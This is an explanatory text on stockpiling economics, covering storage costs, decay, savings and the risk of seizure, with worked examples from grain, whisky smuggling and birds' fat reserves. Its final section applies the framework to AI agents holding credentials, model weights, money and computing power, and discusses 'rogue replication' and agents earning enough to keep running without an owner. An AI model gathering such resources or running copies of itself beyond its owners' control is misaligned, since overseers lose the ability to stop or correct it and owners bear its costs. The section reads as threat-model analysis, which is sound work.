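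Interest, decay and expected loss can set a limit in the same way, but they fall with the price. At a wheat price of $200 a tonne, interest and decay of 7 percent together cost $14 a year, more than twice a storage charge of $6. If a glut cuts the price to $20, they cost only $1.40, while the storage charge is still $6. This is why the storage model had a maximum stock only when the storage charge was positive.

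The charge per unit may also rise as the stock grows. *Uses of Sampling Techniques & Inventory Control with Capacity Constraints* (2016) cites a series of two-warehouse models, in which goods are split between two stores. Suppose our holder has a shed for 40 units, where storing each unit costs her $1 a year, and can rent more space at $4 a unit. The 40th unit is worth $2.50 to her, so she fills the shed and rents nothing. If every unit were worth twice as much to her, she would rent space for ten more.

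### Physical ceilings

Decay can limit a stock even if its owner wants as much as she can get. Suppose that each year she loses 20 percent of her stock and then receives 10 units. Starting from nothing, she has 10 units after the first delivery, 18 after the second, 33.6 after the fifth and 44.6 after the tenth. At 50 units, her yearly loss would equal the 10 units she receives, so 50 is a physical ceiling that a stock starting below it can never exceed.

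The ceiling of 50 equals the yearly inflow multiplied by the average life of a unit, which is five years here. It would be the same if every unit lasted exactly five years. Her stock ends up at the lower of this ceiling and her chosen limit. If another unit is no longer worth its cost once she has 30, her stock stops at 30 and the ceiling has no effect.

A ceiling of this kind stays fixed only if the inflow is constant. If deliveries grow by 5 percent a year, the stock eventually grows by 5 percent a year too, and stays at about 4.2 times the latest delivery. Reproduction also raises the ceiling. If each year's births replace 15 percent of the stock, the net loss falls from 20 percent to 5 percent and the ceiling rises from 50 to 200, while if births replace 20 percent, there is no ceiling.

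Obsolescence, which Kumar (2019) defines as the replacement of products by newer and better ones, belongs in δ but does not limit the number of units. A shop's old phones lose value every year, which is a reason to stock fewer of them, but they stay on the shelf until someone removes them.

Limited storage space also limits a stockpile, as in the storage model with a capacity limit. But if a farmer can pay for a second bin, the limit becomes a cost, and whether she stores more depends on what the extra grain is worth.

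### Ordering goods that decay

*Inventory models for managing deteriorating products* (Perez and Torres) reviews 317 articles on stocks that spoil, from 2001 to 2018 alone. *Inventory Control of Deteriorating Items* (Philip, 1972) sets out the equations of an early model by Ghare and Schrader (1963).

In this model, customers use the stock at a known rate while a constant share of whatever remains decays. The owner allows no shortages, and replaces spoiled goods only with the next order. If D is yearly demand and each order lasts t years, the order must be a little larger than demand:

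Order size ≈ Dt + δDt²/2

The second term is the amount that spoils before anyone uses it. Replacing it costs δPDt/2 a year, which is δP times the average stock. Interest costs rP times the average stock, so decay adds to the holding cost in the same way as interest. As long as little spoils between orders, the best order size is close to what the square-root rule gives with h = (r + δ)P + k.

Suppose a bakery uses 1,200 sacks of flour a year at $20 each, pays $30 per delivery and faces interest of 10 percent. If the flour doesn't spoil and storage is free, the bakery should order about 190 sacks at a time. If flour spoils at 30 percent a year, the annual holding cost per sack, h, rises from $2 to $8 and the best order falls to about 95. The bakery then loses only about 14 sacks a year, because each sack spends little time in the storeroom.

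Decay can also be almost the whole holding cost. Philip describes Emmons's 1968 model of radioactive generators, which an owner replaces when their activity falls to a minimum useful level. The model ignores interest and storage because they are tiny compared with the decay. If the price is proportional to the initial activity and ordering has no fixed cost, the model's best initial activity is about 2.7 times the minimum. A fixed ordering cost equal to the price of the minimum activity raises this to about 3.6 times.

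Philip's own model uses the Weibull distribution, a standard description of how long things last, to let the decay rate rise or fall with age. Any Weibull distribution has a finite average life, so a stock with a steady inflow still has a ceiling, even if the oldest units decay very slowly. *Optimum Production for a heaped stock dependent breakable item through variational principle*, a 2020 paper, covers goods that break while stored in a heap. In its linear version, breakage is proportional to the stock, so the decay rate is constant.

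When demand is uncertain, the owner must also decide how low to let the stock fall before reordering. *A Heuristic Lot Size Reorder Point Model for Decaying Inventories* gives an approximate rule for stock that decays. In thirty simulated test cases, the rule's cost differed by at most 2.77 percent from that of the best policy the simulation found.

### Paying to slow decay

A holder may be able to slow decay by paying for refrigeration, better packaging or rustproofing. *ANFIS and metaheuristics for green supply chain with inspection and rework* (2024) mentions a 2019 model in which a producer facing a carbon tax invests in preservation. When holders can do this, they choose part of their holding cost, and the effect on the stockpile's limit depends on whether they pay for preservation per unit or for the whole store.

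Suppose a $100 item decays at 20 percent a year, which costs its owner $20 a year, and every $2 a year spent on packaging halves the decay rate. The owner minimizes the combined cost of decay and packaging by spending about $5.60 a year on packaging for each item. This cuts decay to 2.9 percent a year and the combined cost from $20 to about $8.50. The owner will hold more items than before, but the annual cost of holding each one is still well above zero, so it can still limit the stockpile.

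A cold store is different because one machine cools everything in it. The figures in the table hold if every $1,000 a year spent on cooling halves the decay rate of the entire stock and the owner spends the amount that minimizes her total cost.

| Items in stock | Best spending on cooling | Decay rate | Items lost a year | Cost of decay and cooling per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0 | 20% | 10 | $20.00 |
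| 100 | $471 | 14.4% | 14.4 | $19.14 |
| 1,000 | $3,793 | 1.44% | 14.4 | $5.24 |
| 10,000 | $7,115 | 0.14% | 14.4 | $0.86 |

Once a stock passes about 72 items, the number lost each year levels off at 14.4, because the owner buys just enough extra cooling to offset any further growth. Losses therefore don't limit the stock of an owner who adds more than 14.4 items a year. If she adds 15 a year, the stock passes 72 and keeps growing, but if she adds 10, it still stops at 50. Interest still costs her $5 an item (5 percent of $100), which can give her a reason to stop adding more.

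The last row is optimistic because real cooling doesn't keep halving decay forever. But in general, decay deters a large holder less than a small one if the holder can spread the cost of protection across the whole stock.

### Costs that fall with scale

When the cost per unit falls as the stock grows, comparing cost and income one unit at a time can give the wrong answer. If a storage tank's yearly cost is proportional to its surface area, a tank of the same shape that holds eight times as much oil costs only four times as much. Suppose storing x tonnes costs $10 × x^(2/3) a year and each tonne brings in $1 a year.

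The first tonne costs $10 and brings in $1, so an owner who looked only at that tonne would never build a tank. But from about 296 tonnes onward, each extra tonne brings in more than it adds to the cost, and above 1,000 tonnes the tank as a whole is profitable. A tank for 8,000 tonnes costs $4,000 a year and brings in $8,000. If the owner can always find a use for another tonne, there is no best size, because some larger tank would always earn more.

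In practice, buyers will want only a limited amount of oil. The owner should hold nothing if they want at most 800 tonnes, and 5,000 tonnes if they want 5,000. Near the break-even point, she should store nothing for a market of 990 tonnes but the full amount for a market of 1,010. A higher holding cost therefore mostly affects whether an owner stores at all, and does little to restrain those who already store a lot. This is also why the shop in the (S,s) example had no best maximum stock when its storage cost leveled off too early.

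### Stocks that earn their keep

Suppose a ewe is worth $200. Each year, interest on that value is 5 percent, 12 percent of ewes die or grow too old, and 1 percent are stolen, for a total of 18 percent. Shearing and the vet cost another $10. If the ewe's lambs and wool bring in $60 after paying for feed, her own return is 30 percent and her user cost is (0.18 − 0.30) × $200 + $10, or −$14. The farmer gains $14 a year from each ewe kept, so holding costs give the farmer no reason to stop adding to the flock.

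The flat charge matters here too. At the same percentages, a ewe worth only $60 would have a user cost of $2.80, because $10 for shearing and the vet is large compared with her value. So g must exceed r + δ + λ by enough to cover k as well.

Pasture usually limits the size of the flock. As the flock grows there is less grass for each sheep, so each additional ewe adds less to the flock's output. The farmer stops adding ewes when one more would add only $46, which is 23 percent of the ewe's value and makes the user cost zero. Holding costs help limit the flock only because the return falls as the flock grows. If the farmer could always get more land at the same rent, and the price of lamb did not fall however many she sold, the return would stay at 30 percent and nothing in the formula would limit the flock.

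### Interest rates below zero

A low enough real interest rate can also make the user cost negative, even without any own return. Money left in the bank then loses purchasing power, and grain may lose less. Gouel and colleagues warn that if rates are negative enough for long enough, demand for inventories becomes unbounded and the storage model has no finite equilibrium.

Their condition for avoiding this, mentioned earlier, uses the yield on bonds of very long maturity, κ. Let q_n be today's price of a safe bond that pays one unit of purchasing power after n years. Then:

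κ = the limit of −ln(q_n)/n as n grows

The condition is κ + δ > 0. With a constant interest rate, κ is ln(1 + r), or roughly r, so this is the usual requirement that r + δ be positive. With a changing rate, κ may be well below the average rate. The table applies the formula to an invented case in which, over the long run, the real rate is 4 percent half the time and −3 percent the other half.

| Chance that next year's rate is the same as this year's | Average rate | Long-run yield κ | Decay rate needed |
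|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.38% | none |
| 90% | 0.5% | −0.10% | above 0.10% |
| 95% | 0.5% | −0.61% | above 0.61% |
| 99% | 0.5% | −2.18% | above 2.18% |

Long runs of negative rates matter most because the bond's price is an average over all possible futures, and the futures in which losses compound for decades raise that average a great deal. A trader in durable goods also gains most in those futures. Gouel and colleagues find that κ falls as rates become more variable or more persistent. But at the values they estimate from US rates, the condition holds even for a good that doesn't decay.

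They also prove that the condition is necessary in a standard version of the model, which has no flat storage charge and a price that rises without limit as supply approaches zero. Today's price is always at least next year's expected price after discounting and decay, or traders would buy more. They average both sides of this inequality over all market conditions, with weights chosen so that next year's discounted price averages to e^−(κ+δ) times the average price today. The average price is positive, so this multiple can't exceed 1, and κ + δ can't be negative. If stocks sometimes run out, today's price is strictly higher than next year's discounted price in those years, so κ + δ must be strictly positive.

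A flat charge could still stop traders where this condition fails. At a real interest rate of −2 percent and a charge of $6, a tonne of wheat that doesn't decay has a user cost of $2 when its price is $200. The user cost becomes negative only above $300, so holding wheat always costs something in a market whose price never gets that high.

Gouel and colleagues also simulate a one-percentage-point rise in the interest rate that slowly fades. Traders sell, and the price drops at once, then recovers over two to four years. Stocks reach their lowest level more than a year after the rise and still haven't fully recovered four years later. The response is larger for goods that decay slowly, because interest makes up more of their holding cost. If higher rates also weaken the economy and reduce demand, stocks fall at first but later rise above normal, because the low price makes storage attractive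 again. A high interest rate can therefore coincide with large stocks.

### Impatience and savings

Interest is an unusual holding cost because someone receives it as income. A farmer who sells her grain to avoid forgoing interest puts the money in the bank, so she holds more money in place of the grain. Interest can therefore limit how much of her wealth she keeps as grain, but not her total wealth.

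In models of saving, impatience limits the stockpile. Carroll and Shanker's *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* (2025) models households with uncertain incomes and a small chance each year of earning nothing. The households would rather spend now than later, but the smaller their savings, the more they fear a bad year. Their target for savings is the level at which these two motives balance.

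Let R be 1 plus the interest rate, and let β be the weight a household gives to next year's well-being relative to this year's. Without income growth, the usual condition for savings to settle down is Rβ < 1, so the household must discount the future faster than its savings earn interest. With income growing by a factor G each year, Carroll and Shanker use a different condition:

(Rβ)^(1/γ) / G < 1

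Here γ measures aversion to risk. At 5 percent interest, β = 0.96 and γ = 2, Rβ is 1.008 and the first condition fails. If income grows by 3 percent a year, the second ratio is about 0.97 and its condition holds. This condition guarantees a target only for the whole population's ratio of wealth to income, so the amount saved still grows with income. A target for each household requires a stricter condition, because a permanent drop in a household's income immediately raises its savings relative to its income. In this example, the stricter condition fails if permanent changes in income have a standard deviation of about 20 percent a year.

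*Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty* (Chamberlain and Wilson, 2000) shows that if a household is patient enough to discount the future at a rate below the long-run interest rate, its consumption eventually grows without bound. If the two rates are equal, consumption generally settles at a finite level when income is certain, but still grows without bound when income is sufficiently unpredictable. The paper also reports Schechtman's 1976 result that if a household doesn't discount the future, earns no interest and can't borrow, its consumption settles at its average income while its savings go to infinity.

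The conditions for grain and for savings have the same form: holding must earn less than the rate at which the holder discounts the future. The table omits storage charges and income growth. In it, ρ is the household's discount rate, so β = 1/(1 + ρ).

| | Traders storing grain | Household saving money |
|---|---|---|
| Return from holding | −δ | r |
| Discount rate | r, set by the market | ρ, set by impatience |
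| Condition for a finite stock | r + δ > 0 | ρ > r |
| No interest and no impatience | finite if grain decays | no limit if income is uncertain |

For some preferences, the household's condition isn't enough to set a limit. Chamberlain and Wilson cite an example by Schechtman and Escudero in which consumption grows without limit even though Rβ is below 1.

A perfectly patient holder can therefore still face a limit on a physical stock. Suppose the workshop in the first section cared about savings ten years away as much as savings today, and its money could earn nothing elsewhere. It would lose no interest on the $40 part, but rust, losses and shelf space would still cost $2 a year. The third spare saves $5 and the fourth saves $1, so the workshop would keep three spares, as before. If its money could earn 5 percent elsewhere, the workshop would lose that interest on each spare, however patient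 it was. It would still stop at three spares and put the rest of its money into bonds, where Chamberlain and Wilson's result gives no limit.

Models of saving also differ in whether the condition must hold every year or only in the long run. *Conditional Impatience and Concavity of Consumption Functions* (2026) requires the expected value of βR to be at most 1 at every date, and uses this to show that richer households spend a smaller part of each extra dollar, under certain assumptions about their preferences. In a storage market, the equivalent condition can fail for years at a time and the stock will still be finite, as long as κ + δ is positive.

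The risk of losing some of her grain gives a trader less reason to hold it, while a household that depends on its savings may save more because of the same risk. In the user cost, λ measures only the average loss, and a higher λ always means a smaller stock. But *A Theory of the Saving Rate of the Rich* (2020) shows that when savers can lose capital, the share of an extra dollar that they spend may fall to zero as they get richer, so that they save almost all of it.

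## The risk of detection, theft or seizure as a holding cost

In the user cost, the chance of loss, λ, works like a rate of rust that removes a fixed share of the stock. Theft and seizure are less regular. A large hoard may be easier to find than a small one, and the owner may go to prison as well as lose the goods. The risk may also come from buying the goods rather than keeping them.

In an invented example, a smuggler keeps x cases of untaxed whisky in a barn. All values are in units of the price of one case. The stock is worth 10·ln(1 + x) a year to her, so one more case adds about 10/(1 + x) a year. Interest, space and breakage cost 0.20 per case a year. The table shows how many cases she should keep under different risks of a raid.

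| Risk | Best stock | Yearly chance of a raid at that stock | Yearly cost of one more case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 5% a year, whatever the stock | 39 | 5% | 0.25 |
| 0.5% a year for each case | 22.5 | 11.3% | 0.43 |
| 0.5% a year for each case, and capture costs her a further 20 | 19.3 | 9.6% | 0.49 |

### A constant chance of loss

If officers raid one barn in twenty each year, chosen at random, and take everything in it, the risk adds an average of 5% of a case's value to the smuggler's yearly cost of holding it. As long as she can restock at once, her average loss is the same as if they took one case in twenty every year.

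A constant risk of seizure acts like extra interest, as the risk of theft does for cash held by Italian households. A case she plans to sell for 1 in a year is worth (1 − λ)/(1 + r) today. If r and λ are both 5 percent, that is about 0.905, the same as with no raids and an interest rate of 10.5 percent. The effect compounds, so a case to be sold in ten years is worth 0.61 today without raids and 0.37 with them.

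### A chance that grows with the stock

A larger hoard takes up more room, and more people are likely to know about it. If each case adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a raid, and a raid takes everything, the expected yearly loss from a hoard of x cases is 0.005x × x, or 0.005x² cases. One more case adds about 0.01x to that loss. Half of this is the risk to the new case, and the other half is the added risk to the others.

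If she counted only the risk to the new case, which is an easy mistake, she would keep 28.3 cases instead of 22.5. The growing risk can also limit her stock where a constant risk can't. If every case brought her 1 a year however many she had, she would keep adding cases under a constant 5 percent risk but stop at 80 under the growing risk.

She can reduce this cost by splitting the stock. With two barns, each holds half as much and is half as likely to attract a raid, which halves the expected loss. Her best stock rises to 28.3 cases with two barns and to 40.6 with ten. This works only if officers who find one barn learn nothing about the rest.

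### Losing more than the stock

If capture also costs her 20, through a fine or time in prison, her best stock falls from 22.5 cases to 19.3. This is because each case raises her annual chance of capture by 0.5 percentage points, which adds 0.10 a year to her expected costs. If the added loss were 200 instead, her best stock would be 6.9 cases, and at 1,960 or more she would keep none.

The size of the penalty affects the size of her stock only because a larger stock makes capture more likely. If the risk were 5 percent whatever she kept, a penalty of 20 would cost her 1 a year on average with 5 cases in the barn or with 50, so she would still keep 39. A penalty above about 540 would make her give up smuggling altogether, because its average cost would exceed the roughly 27 a year she gains at 39 cases.

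Extra barns don't protect her from prison if any one of them can lead officers to her, because ten barns with a tenth of the whisky in each give about the same total chance of capture as one full barn. With ten barns and a penalty of 20, her best stock is 29.4 cases, compared with 40.6 if she risks only the whisky.

To keep restraining her, the risk also has to keep rising as she adds cases. Suppose officers have time to raid only one barn in ten each year, so her risk stops rising once it reaches 10 percent, at 20 cases. Each case beyond the twentieth then costs her 0.30 a year, and with a penalty of 20 she does better with 32 cases than with 19.

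### Risk in acquiring

Sometimes keeping the goods is fairly safe and fetching them is dangerous. Suppose the smuggler sells 100 cases a year, each trip across the border costs her 1, and each case costs 0.25 a year to keep. Under the square-root rule, she fetches about 28 cases at a time and has 14 in the barn on average. If each crossing also carries a 5 percent chance of an arrest that costs her 60, the risk adds 3 to the cost of a trip. She should now fetch about 57 cases at a time, which roughly halves the number of crossings and doubles her average stock to 28.

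Stricter border checks can therefore increase the amount in the barn. This depends on the risk being the same for every trip. If she has a 5 percent chance of losing each load, she loses an average of 5 percent of her whisky however she divides it, so the expected loss of the whisky itself doesn't affect the size of her loads.

If large loads are easier to spot, she may prefer small ones. Suppose each case in a load adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an arrest. Halving the load halves the chance per trip but doubles the number of trips, so the expected yearly penalty stays the same. But the expected yearly loss of whisky grows with the load, which lowers the best load from 28 cases to 21.

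### Fat reserves in small birds

The fat a small bird carries in winter is a stock with this kind of risk. It keeps the bird alive through long nights and bad weather, but a heavy bird may be easier for a hawk to catch. Lima (1986), in *Predation Risk and Unpredictable Feeding Conditions*, described the weight a wintering bird maintains as a trade-off between starvation and predation. If starvation were the only risk, the bird should be as fat as possible.

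McNamara and Houston (1990), in *The value of fat reserves and the tradeoff between starvation and predation*, worked out the trade-off for a 19-gram bird. In a range of models, they found that each extra unit of fat cuts the remaining chance of starving by roughly the same proportion. Total deaths from starvation and predation are lowest at an intermediate level of reserves. This level rises when the weather gets colder, the bird finds less food or it has to search longer. If several of these conditions worsen at once, the level rises by more than the sum of the separate effects.

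In a simplified version with invented numbers, a bird with no fat has a 50 percent chance of starving during the winter, and every half gram of fat halves that chance. Each gram also adds one percentage point to the chance that a hawk kills the bird. The sum of the two risks is lowest at about 3.1 grams, where the bird has a 0.7 percent chance of starving and a 3.1 percent added chance of being killed by a hawk. Doubling the added risk per gram lowers the best reserve by exactly half a gram, the amount that halves the risk of starvation. Birds carrying the best amount of fat would rarely starve, so a low rate of starvation does not show that starvation is unimportant.

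Like a smuggler who faces a heavy penalty, the bird can lose more than what it carries, because a hawk that catches it takes its life along with its fat. Each extra gram of fat makes capture more likely. If hawks caught fat and thin birds equally often, the bird would have almost no reason to stay thin.

Getting fat can also be dangerous, because a bird has to feed in the open to do it. *Winter body mass and over-ocean flocking as components of danger management*, a study of wintering shorebirds, treats this exposure as a separate risk from carrying the fat. Unlike the smuggler's risk per trip, it grows with the time the bird spends feeding, so larger meals don't avoid it. *Diurnal mass gain strategies and perceived predation risk in the great tit* (2005) looked at when birds put on weight during the day to tell the two risks apart. Its results are better explained by heavier birds flying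 less well than by their spending longer exposed.

Walters (2017) points out that many models simply assume that extra weight makes escape harder. Some flight tests found that heavier birds take off more slowly or less steeply, but others found little difference. In Walters's own experiment with cowbirds, signs of predators changed the birds' weight and fat but not their ability to escape.

Animals can also store food outside their bodies, where it doesn't slow them down. Speakman (2018), in *The evolution of body fatness*, notes that other animals can steal a cache of nuts and fungi can rot it, while body fat faces neither risk. But a chipmunk's winter cache may hold as much energy as fat weighing more than ten times the animal itself, while the most fat an animal can carry is about 40 percent of its body weight. Brodin (2000), in *Why do hoarding birds gain fat in winter in the wrong way?*,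 notes that birds that hoard food can manage with less body fat than birds that don't. When one form of a stock brings a risk that grows with its size, a holder may reduce that form and build up another.

### Great tits and sparrowhawks

The decline and recovery of Britain's sparrowhawks created an accidental experiment on how risky it is for small birds to carry fat. Pesticides had severely reduced the number of sparrowhawks by the 1960s, and the hawks recovered after the government restricted the chemicals. Geer's *Effects of Nesting Sparrowhawks on Nesting Tits* reports that they disappeared from Wytham Woods, near Oxford, in the mid-1960s and bred there again from 1973. They then took 20 to 25 percent of the great tits and blue tits during the breeding season, though the number of breeding tits didn't fall.

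Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins (1995), in *Predation risk and the cost of being fat*, tracked the weight of British great tits from 1950 onward and linked changes in weight to changes in the number of hawks. The tits lost weight in particular regions when hawks returned there, which makes a nationwide cause such as the weather less likely. They also found that individual tits had adjusted their own weight, as the trade-off predicts for birds that respond to danger, so the lighter populations cannot be explained only by hawks eating the fattest birds.

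Later work makes the hawks look less important. Furness and Robinson (2018), in *Long‐term declines in winter body mass of tits throughout Britain and Ireland*, analysed more than 900,000 measurements of great tits, blue tits and coal tits from 1965 to 2017. All three species became lighter in winter. Great tits lost about 0.019 grams a year, or about 1 gram (5 percent of their weight) over the whole period. Part of the measured decline may be due to volunteers catching birds earlier in the day in later years, before the birds had finished feeding. For young blue tits in January, allowing for the time of capture reduced the decline by a quarter.

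Furness and Robinson then compared midwinter weights with temperature and with an index of hawk numbers in England. For the year 2000, they estimate that a rise of one standard deviation in temperature lowered weight by 0.09 standard deviations, while the same rise in hawk numbers lowered it by only 0.004. Their model lets both effects change over time, and its figures imply a hawk effect of about 0.02 in 1975, still less than a fifth of the temperature effect. Neither factor explained a further steady decline in weight of about 0.6 standard deviations over forty years. They suggest that people putting out more food for garden birds may have caused some of this decline, since a bird with a reliable feeder needs less fat.

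They give two more reasons to doubt that hawks caused the whole decline. Hawk numbers levelled off in the 1990s, and tits lost weight only in winter although hawks hunt all year. The seasonal argument is weaker than it looks, because birds carry most of their spare fat in winter, when they need it to avoid starving, and so have more to lose then.

The small hawk effect is also hard to interpret. Hawks were increasing for much of the period, so weight loss that they caused may have been attributed to the time trend in the model. The hawk index starts in December 1974, so it leaves out the 1960s, when there were very few hawks. It also covers the whole of England, so it doesn't capture the regional differences in timing that Gosler and colleagues relied on. Gosler and colleagues' study is therefore a better test of whether hawks affected weight at all, though Furness and Robinson's is more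 useful for identifying other factors that affected it.

Other studies favour other causes. *Recent changes in body weight and wing length among some British passerine birds* (Yom-Tov, Yom-Tov and colleagues) tested whether warming had made birds lighter, using 14 species at two English sites. Great tits at one site, Treswell Wood, became steadily lighter between 1973 and 2003. *Not-so-great tits* (López-Idiáquez, Cole and colleagues) attributes a long-term fall in adult weight to conditions early in life. A bird that grew up small may weigh less without having chosen to carry less fat.

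Even where predators do reduce birds' fat, the birds may not be choosing to carry less. In *Life balance*, published in Oikos, great tits had smaller fat reserves where the risk from owls was high, but extra food offset the effect. Frightened birds may eat less. In that case, the owls limit how much fat the birds can store by reducing their food intake, and the birds would carry more if they could get the food.

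Speakman calls the evidence that predation selects against high levels of fat "quite strong" but the evidence that starvation selects against low levels "relatively weak". He proposes that animals store fat mainly to survive illnesses that stop them eating. If so, predation would still limit how much fat they store.

### Using a resource before it disappears

An owner who expects to lose something can also use it sooner. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model the owner of a digital tool that works only until someone discovers and fixes the weakness it depends on. Each year she knows how much is at stake and chooses whether to use the tool or wait for a more important occasion. The model has these variables:

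- T is the threshold, the lowest stakes at which she uses the tool.
- p is the chance that the stakes in a given year reach the threshold, and G is her average gain when they do.
- P is persistence, the chance that the tool still works next year if she doesn't use it.
- S is stealth, the chance that it still works next year if she does.
- w is the value today of a dollar next year.

If she uses the tool, she gets G now and a chance S of still having it next year. If she waits, she has only the chance P of still having it. Its value V is therefore:

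V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

Solving for V gives:

V = pG / [1 − wP + pw(P − S)]

Persistence multiplies the discount factor, just as a constant risk of raids did for the smuggler. With a discount factor w of 0.9 and persistence P of 0.8, waiting a year reduces the tool's value as much as a 39 percent interest rate would. With no risk of loss, the equivalent rate would be 11 percent.

Axelrod and Iliev calculate the best threshold when the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, w is 0.9, and using the tool halves its chance of surviving the year.

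| Persistence | Best threshold | Chance of use in a year, if it still works | Value of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 100% | 3.66 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 83% | 4.87 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 67% | 5.77 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 50% | 7.69 |

With a persistence of 0.1, the owner uses the tool immediately, however little is at stake. If the tool could never stop working on its own, she would wait for stakes of at least 4. The risk of loss makes the tool less valuable, so she has less reason to acquire one, but it also makes her quicker to use any she has. A stockpile may therefore be smaller because owners are using up their tools, which would not reassure anyone worried about that use.

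Stealth has the opposite effect. If persistence stays at 0.8, raising stealth from 0.1 to 0.7 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1, because the owner loses less of the tool's future value by using it. She waits longer when using the tool is more likely to expose it, and less when the tool is more likely to be discovered while idle. A defender who searches harder may increase both risks, and in the model, whether the owner then waits longer or acts sooner depends on which risk rises more. In the table, both rise together and she uses the tool sooner.

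The model covers a single tool, and the owner can't buy another. It also takes the other side's behavior as given. Axelrod and Iliev leave a version with two active opponents for future work.

### When the risk of loss increases the stock

Expected losses can also make a holder want a larger stockpile. Suppose an expedition leaves food depots along its route and needs to find at least one intact on the way back. Finding one is worth $10,000 to the expedition. Each depot costs $40 to set up, and bears destroy each one independently with the same probability. A second depot helps only if bears destroy the first and leave the second intact, so its value rises from nothing when there is no risk to $900 when the risk is 10 percent.

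| Chance of losing each depot | Best number of depots |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 10% | 3 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 90% | 31 |
| 99% | 92 |
| 99.7% | 0 |

In the last row, even the first depot has only a 0.3 percent chance of surviving, which is worth $30, so the expedition sets up none. In the earlier rows, a higher risk leads to more depots. If a single flood would destroy all the depots, the expedition would never want more than one, because a second would be useless.

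More generally, suppose a share λ of the stock disappears before its owner can use or replace it. If she starts with x units, she has y = (1 − λ)x left, which give her a benefit of B(y). An extra unit at the start is worth (1 − λ)B′(y), where B′ is the benefit of one more surviving unit. A higher λ lowers the first factor but raises the second, because she has fewer units left. It makes her want a larger starting stock if a 1 percent fall in y raises B′ by more than 1 percent.

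The smuggler's whisky doesn't meet this condition, because a 1 percent fall in her stock raises the value of the next case by slightly less than 1 percent. The condition does hold for someone who needs a particular amount. For example, a hospital that must have 100 doses next winter and expects to lose a fifth of its stock should buy 125. The savers in the last section who put more aside because they might lose some of it have the same kind of need.

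A threat to future supplies can have a similar effect even when the existing stock is safe. A shopkeeper who expects an import ban next month has a reason to fill the storeroom now. A bird that may have to spend half the day hiding from a hawk, unable to feed, has a reason to carry more fat. Predators can therefore raise or lower a bird's reserves, depending on whether missed meals or extra weight puts it in more danger.

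Some stocks also protect their owner. Suppose a fort with 20 guns has a 10 percent chance of falling in a year, and one more gun would lower this to 9.8 percent. If the fort falls, the defenders lose the guns and suffer damage worth another 500 guns. Their expected loss for the year is worth 52 guns if they have 20, and about 51.1 if they have 21, so the extra gun reduces the expected loss by more than 90 percent of its own price in one year. As long as another gun reduces the danger this much, the risk of seizure gives the defenders a reason to keep adding guns.

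## What an AI system could hold and what it would cost to keep

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses and carries out actions on a computer. It can run commands, send messages and, with access to an account, spend money. Most of what an agent could hold, such as *credentials* and model *weights*, takes up far less room than grain or whisky. A credential is a password or digital key that opens an account or a machine. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run a copy of the model.

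| Resource | Can it be stored? | Upkeep | Loss of value | Own return | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Yes | Electricity, space, repairs | Wears out and goes out of date | Yes, if in use or rented out | High |
| Rented computing time | No | Hourly rent | An unused hour is gone | Only while in use | The provider sees the account and the usage |
| Money | Yes | Small fees | Inflation | Interest, if deposited or lent | High at a bank, varies for cryptocurrency |
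| Credentials | Yes | Almost none | None until the owner cancels them, then total | None unless used | Low when idle, higher in use |
| Running copies | Only while someone pays for the machine | Chips and electricity, or rent | Stop when the machine stops | Yes, if their work pays | High, because they use chips heavily |
| Stored data | Yes | Very little | Goes out of date | Usually none | Low when idle, higher when moved |
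| Model weights | Yes | Very little | Newer models overtake them | None unless run | Low when idle, higher when moved |

### Hardware and rented time

An hour of computing time that goes unused at noon can't be saved for midnight. An agent could hold enough money to rent a machine for a thousand hours, but it would then be stockpiling money rather than computing time.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for two H100s, AI chips made by Nvidia, at $5 to $8 an hour. Two H100s are enough to run a fairly large model whose weights are free to download. Smaller models need only one A100, an older chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Over a year, the two H100s would cost about $44,000 to $70,000 and the A100 about $9,000 to $17,500.

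Owning the machine changes the costs. In an invented example, a server with two H100s costs $60,000, loses 33 percent of its value a year and needs $6,000 a year for electricity, space and repairs. With 5 percent interest on the purchase price, it costs $28,800 a year to keep, or $3.29 an hour. If the owner can rent it out at $5 an hour, she breaks even when customers use it 66 percent of the time. At $8 an hour, she breaks even at 41 percent. If the server lost only 20 percent of its value a year, the break-even points would be 48 and 30 percent.

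A server that stays busier than this earns more than it costs to keep, as the ewe did, so the owner would stop buying more only when customers became scarce or rents fell. An idle server is expensive to hoard because it goes out of date whether or not anyone uses it. It also takes up space in a building and draws power. Because a program can't legally own property, the server belongs to a person or company that is subject to court orders.

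When an agent uses someone else's machine without permission, the owner bears the interest, electricity and wear. The agent's main holding cost is the risk of losing access.

### Earning enough to keep running

In November 2024 METR, a research institute that tests AI systems, described "rogue replication", in which an AI system might get resources and keep running without an owner. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, lists what the system would have to do: earn money, obtain computing power, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt when conditions changed.

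In 2025 models still seemed far from this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, could complete software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, with a 50 percent success rate. Replication was estimated to require completing tasks that take weeks. But Air and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, agents could complete tasks that take a 40-hour working week about sixteen months after GPT-5's release, around the end of 2026.

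Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that an agent can pay its own way when its expected income covers the cost of running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, payment fees, and failed attempts. They cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $1.19 an hour. That would have covered renting one A100 for the week at the bottom of the price range, with about $30 left over, but two H100s would have cost at least $840.

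One good week is weak evidence, and Qu and colleagues find little sign so far that agents can support themselves for long. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test built from real freelance projects, a leading agent completed 2.5 percent of the work to an acceptable standard, though that score is too old to describe current agents. Qu and colleagues also point out that tests rarely measure income and running costs together, so an agent that completes a job successfully may still have lost money on it.

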